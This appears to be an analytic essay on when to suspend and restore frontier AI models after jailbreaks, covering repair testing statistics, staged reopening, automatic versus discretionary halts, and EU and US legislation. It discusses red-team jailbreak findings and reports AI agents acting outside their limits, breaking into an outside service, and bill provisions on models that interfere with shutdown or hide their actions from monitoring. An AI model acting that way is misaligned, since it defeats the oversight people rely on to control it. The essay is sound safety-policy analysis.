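The easiest standard to meet is that the model now resists the reported technique. Anyone who has the report can check this in a few hours. This resistance stops people who can only copy published instructions. Fable 5's new classifier met this standard. But an attacker who understands why the technique worked will try to disguise it.

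Under a stricter standard, the repair must also stop variants of the original prompt. Testers can translate the prompt, rephrase it, spread it over several messages, hide it in a file or apply it to another subject. The developer must keep some variants out of the classifier's training data, because a classifier can do well on examples it was trained on and still miss new ones. This standard suits a jailbreak that is already public, since people will soon post their own versions. Its weakness is that the developer's staff may overlook the same variants when they build the repair and when they test it.

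An independent retest reduces that problem. Outsiders attack the repaired model however they like, including in ways unrelated to the original report. They may also find that the repair created a new vulnerability. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill and the time they have.

A fourth possibility is to require only that the risk be no higher than before the report. The developer accepted that the model had undiscovered jailbreaks when it was released. If jailbreaks are now as hard to find as they were then, keeping the model offline would hold it to a stricter standard than the developer applied at release, and probably stricter than its rivals meet.

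Returning to the old level of risk may not be enough to justify resuming service, because the reported failure is evidence about how high that risk was. Suppose testers spend thousands of hours without finding a serious jailbreak, and a customer then finds one within three days of release. The developer should conclude that more such jailbreaks probably remain than it had thought. With better information, it might never have accepted the original risk.

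The developer should decide when to resume service by comparing the remaining risk with the losses from staying offline, using the same threshold as for the halt. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile when the probability of a serious failure exceeded 10 per cent. Suppose engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that their repair has failed. They commission a retest that would catch a failed repair four times out of five and would never reject a good one. If the retest finds nothing, the probability of a failed repair drops to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 per cent, and the developer should bring the model back even though it can't be certain that the repair works.

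### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers make n attempts to jailbreak the repaired model and all of them fail. Let r be the chance that any single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 failures, the success rate is therefore probably below about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures. One success in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

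A low rate per attempt may still let a persistent attacker succeed:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

A program can send 1,000 prompts in an afternoon, so the developer also has to limit the number of attempts. If it suspends accounts after 20 blocked requests, an attacker with one account and a success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before suspension. But someone who can open 50 accounts gets all 1,000 attempts. A developer that wants to rely on attackers' low success rate should also show that it can detect when one person is using many accounts.

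The calculation fails more seriously when the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each tried in 30 wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Real attackers also learn from each failure. They notice which words trigger a refusal and change them, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse and share it. A success rate measured with a fixed list of prompts is therefore a poor estimate of how often attackers who adapt their prompts will succeed.

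Even without an adversary, such a bound holds only for the conditions tested. In natalizumab's trials, patients received about 18 monthly doses on average, and 1 in 1,000 developed PML, with a 95 per cent range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. By May 2013, the worldwide rate after the drug went on sale was 3.04 per 1,000, according to *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*. Many later patients took the drug for much longer than the trial patients had, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the trials were wrong.

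The calculation is still useful for rejecting bad repairs. If testers get past the safeguards several times in 300 attempts, the model isn't ready, whether or not the attempts were independent. For deciding that a model is ready, hours of skilled and unrestricted effort are a better unit than prompts. If the chance of success per hour is steady, 3,000 hours without a success support a rate below about one per 1,000 hours. A rate just under that limit would still mean about one expected success on the day a popular model returns, if 500 skilled people each spent two hours on it.

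### Returning in stages

A developer can restore access in stages, starting with organisations it has vetted, then established customers, and finally new accounts. It can also restore the model for ordinary writing and coding first, while an older model continues to handle the subject that the jailbreak unlocked. Mythos 5 returned first to a list of approved organisations, and Elevidys to patients who could walk.

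Restoring service in stages limits the damage if the repair fails. But the first stage may teach the developer very little, because vetted customers such as hospitals have no wish to jailbreak the model. A month without trouble among them is no evidence that the safeguards will hold against people who try to jailbreak it. Small companies and foreign users also wait longest, although they did nothing wrong, and this gives large, well-connected firms an advantage over them.

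A developer that restores service in stages, starting with approved customers, can also give hired attackers access in the first stage to test the repair while those customers work. It can make the wait less unfair to everyone else by publishing the conditions for opening the next stage, such as a clean retest and a deadline for the testers to finish. If there is nothing left to learn, the remaining stages only delay people.

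### The price of tighter safeguards

A stricter classifier can let a developer restore a model sooner, but it may then block more requests from honest users. Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless coding requests a day, and the repair raises the share it blocks from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, or by 100,000 requests a day. If each blocked request wastes three minutes, users lose 5,000 hours a day, or about 1.8 million hours a year. A slightly longer halt might have been better for users if it had given engineers time to train a more accurate classifier.

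In most cases the quick repair is still preferable. A halt blocks all 10 million requests, while the stricter classifier blocks a small share of them and can pass those to an older model, as Fable 5's does. The developer can also relax the classifier later, but it may never do so, because small delays for users attract less attention than a new jailbreak would. Publishing the rate of wrongly blocked requests, with a date for reviewing it, would make the delays harder to ignore. The developer could apply looser filters to security professionals, whom cybersecurity filters affect most, once it has checked who they are.

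### Who should certify the repair

The developer's engineers know the most about a repair, but their employer loses revenue until someone approves it. Boeing's experience is a reason to want an outside check. The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In January 2024, the FAA found Boeing's proposed inspection encouraging but still insisted on data from 40 aircraft.

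From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. According to the FAA (2026), eight months of data showed that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, so in July 2026 it gave that authority back to Boeing and kept its own inspections. An AI developer could earn trust in a similar way. The developer and an outside tester would both assess fixes for minor jailbreaks, which are common enough to give a useful comparison, before anyone relied on the developer's judgement about a serious one.

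Critics of outside certification can point out that few people have the skill to test a frontier model's safeguards, and that each additional tester might leak a working jailbreak. Government testers may be slow because they have more to fear from an attack than from a long halt. Outsiders can also miss things. The accident investigators found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems in its records of removed parts.

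These are good reasons to limit the certifier's role, but not to leave the decision to the developer alone. A small outside team could have a fixed number of days to attack the repair and report what it found, for the same fee whatever the result. Whoever ordered the halt would then have to read the report and decide whether to resume service. If the team found nothing and the halt continued, they would have to explain why.

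### Whether a halt should expire

The 2019 grounding order stayed in force until the FAA withdrew it. Airlines and Boeing could ask a court to review it, but the FAA did not have to renew it. A halt could instead lapse after, say, 14 days unless the person responsible extends it and states in writing what danger remains and what would end it.

An expiry date makes a halt less likely to continue just because nobody wants to take the blame for ending it. Users' losses can also grow each week, so a halt that was right at first may no longer be right a month later. With an expiry date, customers would know when the next decision was due, which they did not know during the suspension of Fable 5.

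The serious objection to a halt that expires on a set date is that the danger may still be there. If the 737 MAX grounding had lapsed after two months because of an oversight or a political dispute, airlines could have flown the aircraft with the original software. Attackers could prepare for the date a model's halt expires, and a developer that opposed the halt could wait for that date instead of making the repair.

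This objection counts more against automatically restoring service than against requiring the halt to be renewed. In May 2019 the FAA could have justified an extension in a page, since Boeing had not finished the repair. To guard against a halt lapsing by mistake, its expiry could trigger a narrower restriction, such as limiting access to approved customers, rather than a return to full service.

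Expiry dates are most useful for halts that a government imposes. A developer that has halted its own model already has a strong financial reason to bring it back, so a deadline would add to pressure that is already too strong. Its halt should last until the repair passes its checks, and it should publish regular updates so customers can plan.

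## Automatic or discretionary suspension for frontier models

A developer can decide in advance which events will lead it to switch its model off, or it can have someone judge each failure as it happens. Legislators face the same choice when they give a government the power to suspend models. Stock exchanges and certificate authorities mostly follow fixed rules, while manufacturers mostly rely on judgement. These examples don't show which approach suits AI, because a security failure is harder to measure than a fall in share prices and can spread faster than a defect in a car.

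### Arguments for an automatic rule

The case for halting a model automatically has three premises:

- Harm can grow faster than a committee can meet.
- Developers lose money by halting, so they may delay.
- A rule announced beforehand treats rival developers alike.

An AI system can do harm before people respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits for days before the company began ending the test. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. But an automatic rule saves only the time between noticing a failure and deciding what to do about it, so it doesn't help with a failure that nobody has noticed.

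In the threshold example, a serious failure did $500 million of harm a day, a halt prevented 40 per cent of it, and halting cost $20 million a day. A committee that takes 12 hours to decide saves $10 million in halting costs but, if the failure is real, allows $100 million of preventable harm. The expected net loss from the delay is about $6 million when the probability of a serious failure is 16 per cent and about $80 million when it is 90 per cent. Speed therefore matters most when the trigger is strong evidence of a serious failure.

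Defenders of discretion can reply that one employee with the authority to halt the model would be nearly as fast as software. But that employee may be wrong, like the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the suspicious test run didn't need to stop. A rule tied to the monitoring alert would have stopped the run, but such a rule is workable only if the monitoring tool seldom flags harmless runs.

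The evidence of delayed recalls supports the premise about money. However, a developer that writes its own automatic rule can set the threshold so high that nothing will ever reach it. Someone must also confirm that the triggering event has happened, and a developer could decline to "confirm" a jailbreak, much as General Motors postponed a recall for years by classifying a dangerous stall as an inconvenience. An automatic rule removes the motive to delay only if an outsider can set the threshold and confirm the event. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups made a broader version of this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, partly because outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their own commitments.

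Equal treatment matters because a developer that halts alone loses customers to its rivals, and may prevent little misuse if attackers can switch models too. Suppose one jailbreak works on three companies' models and a common rule halts all three. None of the three gains business from the others, but attackers and honest customers both have fewer models to switch to. A common rule therefore prevents more misuse but also disrupts more legitimate use, so it makes sense mainly for failures grave enough to justify temporarily shutting down a large part of the industry.

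### Arguments against an automatic rule

An automatic rule needs a measurement that people will accept under pressure, and AI has no measurement comparable to a share index. The safety frameworks that developers publish come closest, since they tie safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory. Developers test for these abilities at intervals, which works well for deciding whether to release a model. It works less well for a security failure, because a jailbreak can let more people use a model's dangerous abilities overnight without changing the abilities themselves.

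Some security events are easier to measure. A computer can check whether a deployed model's files still match the approved copy, or whether an unusual amount of data is leaving the servers that hold the weights. Either check would make a good automatic trigger, though usually for isolating one deployment or cutting one connection rather than for a worldwide halt.

Hostile parties could also exploit a fixed trigger. Testers at FAR.AI broke two frontier models for under $300 each. If a confirmed jailbreak automatically stopped a model whose suspension costs $20 million a day, a competitor or an extortionist could cause that loss for a few hundred dollars. Requiring an independent tester to reproduce each jailbreak would eliminate false reports, but not genuine jailbreaks that someone has saved for the day of a rival's product launch. The rule could also require proof that the jailbreak gives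 attackers serious help, but someone would then have to judge how serious the help was, which brings back the discretion the rule was meant to avoid.

Employees might hesitate to file a report that would shut down their company's main product within the hour, especially if they weren't sure it was correct. Some outside researchers might keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with the developer, though others might be keener to report if a halt would make them famous. The fear that people would report less is plausible but untested for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses it by stating that a company's report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues expect this to encourage companies to share information quickly. The provision protects people from blame, but a nervous engineer would still know that the report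 would stop the product. A better remedy is for a report to trigger an investigation with a deadline rather than the halt itself.

Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several American proposals would let the government act when a model threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. For an attack that hasn't happened, one expert may estimate 30 victims and another 300, and both can defend their figures. People argue under a discretionary rule too, but a threshold narrows what they argue about. In June 2026 officials and Anthropic disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was, how the company had handled it and whether the underlying model was too dangerous to release. An agreed threshold might have left only severity in dispute. That is a good reason to give decision-makers a threshold as a guide, even if it would work poorly as an automatic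 trigger.

### Arguments for and against discretion

Security failures of AI models are new and varied, so whoever writes a trigger will probably leave some out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model after a "covered incident", but the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. DHS could argue that the agents had left the test before the break-in, but its lawyers would be debating the wording during an emergency.

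Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, so fixing a trigger for that kind of failure would be premature. The same uncertainty makes judgement difficult. They therefore recommend that developers set out who must escalate an incident, and how, and practise regularly, both of which are possible without knowing exactly what will happen.

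The most familiar objection to discretion is that it causes delay, and the history of recalls supports this. Another is that whoever has discretion can be pressured. In June, officials called Anthropic's chief executive three times in one day to ask for Fable 5's withdrawal. In another case, a hospital group or a bank might call to ask that a model stay on. These pressures may not balance, because the people whom a jailbroken model will harm usually don't know it yet and so don't call to ask for its suspension.

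A decision-maker who has to publish reasons and disclose such contacts may find it easier to resist pressure. An automatic rule gives more protection because there is nobody to persuade after the event. But companies and officials would then put the same pressure on whoever drafts the rule, when few members of the public are paying attention.

### Three invented incidents

To compare the two approaches on particular cases, suppose an automatic rule halts a model worldwide when a tester confirms a universal jailbreak, when someone steals the weights, or when an accredited researcher reports a jailbreak that gives expert-level help with an attack. Under the discretionary rule, the head of security consults the chief executive and then decides whether to halt the model.

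Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak on a popular forum at 10 p.m. on a Friday. By 10:30, an on-call tester has confirmed that it unlocks help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Under the automatic rule, the model is halted immediately. Under the discretionary rule, the decision comes 14 hours later because the head of security is on a long flight. With the figures used above, halting at once prevents about $117 million of harm over those 14 hours and costs about $12 million.

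Now suppose the model is weaker. The jailbreak does only $50 million of harm a day, and a halt prevents only 10 per cent of it because most attackers can get equal help elsewhere. The same 14 hours offline prevent about $3 million of harm and still cost $12 million. The automatic rule does much better than the discretionary one with the powerful model but worse with the weak one, because its trigger does not depend on the amount of harm or the available substitutes. The discretionary rule fails with the powerful model because the company did not appoint a deputy.

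In another incident, a developer discovers that an intruder copied its model's weights a week ago. The service is working normally. The automatic rule would cut off every customer without affecting the stolen copy, while a sensible decision-maker would leave the service on. Discretion could still go wrong, because a chief executive facing angry politicians may switch off the model just to be seen to act. But discretion at least lets the company shut down the servers if the theft is still under way.

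In the last incident, an accredited researcher claims that a narrow jailbreak gives expert-level help with attacks on one kind of industrial controller. The developer replies that weaker models give the same help. The automatic rule halts the model based on this single report. If the rule required both sides to agree on the severity first, the model would keep running while they argued.

Suppose the developer's engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the researcher is right. In the earlier example, blocking one subject was worthwhile if that chance was above about 1.3 per cent, and a full halt only if it was above 36 per cent. The developer should therefore block questions about the controller and leave the rest of the model running. The discretionary rule allows this, but it lets the company that would lose money from a halt judge how severe the failure is. Outside testers could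 settle much of the dispute in a day or two by trying the same technique on this model and its rivals.

### Mixed designs

A developer can let software impose narrower measures and leave the worldwide halt to people. Software can act on weaker evidence when its mistakes cost less, and in the earlier example the block cost a tenth as much per day as the halt. Fable 5's classifiers already worked this way on individual requests. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe a similar two-level arrangement in a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on its development or release. Those lines concern a model's abilities, but a developer could set similar ones for failures of a deployed model.

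Automatic restrictions can cause harm in combination even when each one follows the rules. In August 2015, stock exchanges' pauses in trading single shares each followed the rule, but together they helped to distort the prices of some funds. An AI developer's software might likewise block coding, then web access, then long tasks, until it had almost halted the model without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, automatic restrictions could lapse after a day unless someone confirmed them, and a person could review them whenever several were in force at once.

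An automatic deadline for deciding whether to suspend a model, counted from the first credible report, would deal with the slow escalation seen at General Motors. Reporting laws already set similar deadlines, but they require companies to tell officials what happened, not to decide what to do about it. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU code allows two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

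The deadline should apply only to deciding whether to halt the model, since customers may need longer to prepare for a halt, as many of DigiCert's customers did to replace their certificates. If there is only a deadline, a busy manager can meet it by writing "no halt" at the last minute. Requiring an estimate of the harm from halting and from not halting would make this harder and give reviewers something to check later.

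The company also has to settle what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Under a default halt, the company suspends the model, and a named body may lift the suspension. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the model running. The 2025 pause of the gene therapy Elevidys partly supports this approach, because the FDA asked for a full stop and then let treatment resume for lower-risk patients ten days later. A default halt is reasonable when a jailbreak of an exceptionally capable model is already public, but it would be pointless after most thefts of weights.

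The named body may leave the model off because nobody wants to be blamed for an attack that happens after it is restored. The AI Kill Switch Act would make this worse. A company could ask DHS to reconsider an order, but the request would count as refused if DHS did not answer within five days. It would be fairer to reduce the halt to a narrower measure, such as limiting access to approved customers, when the reviewing body misses its deadline.

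An independent decision-maker would not share the developer's financial motive to delay, but could still miss a danger for lack of information, as the US vehicle regulator did with General Motors and Takata. Anyone deciding whether to suspend an AI model would need testers who work at weekends and direct access to the developer's logs.

An official who is independent of companies can still be subject to political pressure. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the House, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, but would not need that official's agreement. The secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, so a quarrel between the White House and a developer could influence the decision. The under secretary might also have few resources, a criticism made in the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing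 office*.

These designs can work together. On the Friday night of the public jailbreak, software could within minutes start sending all requests on dangerous subjects to an older model. A deputy on call might have four hours to decide whether to halt the model worldwide. If the deputy did not decide in that time, the model would shut down until an independent body had reviewed the evidence.

### Who may order a halt today

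A developer can halt its own hosted model at any time, and the cloud companies that resell it can stop offering it. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may also request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for newer models, and August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025.

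The United States has no law designed for suspending AI models, which is partly why the government used export controls in June. Two House bills would create one. The U.S. House of Representatives records that the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on 23 July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, and LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

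By 11 September, senators were debating a third approach, a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge it in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or published any text. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

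Anthropic has also written a bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

| Law or proposal | Status | Trigger | Appeal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | None specified; the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts can review fines | None specified |
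| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | An incident that has already occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Petition to DHS within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days; neither suspends the order automatically | None specified |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Hearing at the Commerce Department; court review once there is a final order | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on new findings |
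| Senate talks | Stalled; no text | Models judged unsafe | Federal court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised a partial rewrite | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | A court must approve the block first | Not reported |

The EU power is broad but poorly suited to an emergency. The Commission may request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model, the most drastic measure, adds no such condition, although EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may begin a dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any measure.

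If the provider refuses, the Commission must follow a procedure that includes written observations and access to the file. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the prospect of a fine months later may not stop a jailbreak from spreading in the meantime. The law also governs the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users and keeping the model running elsewhere.

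The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a faster halt, but usually too late for a jailbreak, because DHS could order a halt only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. A universal jailbreak posted online would probably not qualify until someone had used it to cause great harm, unless DHS stretched the definition of a loss of control. The bill is better suited to agents that act on their own, since it also covers models that interfere with a shutdown or hide their actions from monitoring.

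The bill's most useful provision may be the requirement that large developers maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law currently guarantees this ability. DHS would have to consider whether halting a model could disrupt critical infrastructure and keep its orders proportionate to the incident. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Some developers might earn more than that by keeping a popular model running, but DHS could also ask the attorney general to take them to court.

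The FRONTIER Act would correct much of what was wrong with the June order against Anthropic. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the suspension, and lift it once they were met. An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, so officials could let approved customers keep using the model from the first day. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The act would close every other federal route to restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even to the president. Officials could still try to use export controls for a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access.

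The bill gives developers much weaker protection in the first weeks. A provisional order could last 45 days, and until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fitted within that period. The developer could request a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but the department would hold the hearing itself and could take 30 days to decide.

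Anthropic's main defence in June, that rival models gave the same answers, might also have been weaker under the bill. The bill does not count public information as a catastrophic risk, but only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This wording prevents developers with weak safeguards from using one another's models as an excuse, but it could also lead to a halt that barely affects attackers, because they could get the same answers from a rival model.

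The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from halting, which works well when model weights are stolen. The developer would have to report the theft as a "critical safety incident", but the secretary could suspend the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The objection is fair for smaller failures that add up, such as thousands of abusive images. But when a theft leaves the service unaffected, the restriction would prevent a useless halt.

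Anthropic's draft gives developers the most protection because a judge would have to agree before the government blocked a model. Getting a judge's approval need not take weeks, since the court in the DigiCert case acted within about a day. The standard of proof may be a bigger obstacle than delay. A halt can be worthwhile when the chance of a serious failure is 16 per cent, but a judge who must find a danger "foreseeable and imminent" may well want more certainty than that.

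The draft would also bar every other agency or official from suspending a model. Critics say the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making models harder to stop, having lost two to a government order in June. An earlier Anthropic policy framework was more permissive. It would have let governments act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rewrite Anthropic promised in October concerns the parts of the draft that override state laws, not the court's role.

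The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both give outside evaluators up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, though the FRONTIER Act also calls for a referral as soon as practicable. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and check their independence, while Anthropic's draft would only have them register. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI fears that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A government that relied on such evaluators might learn of a failure only after attackers had begun to exploit it.
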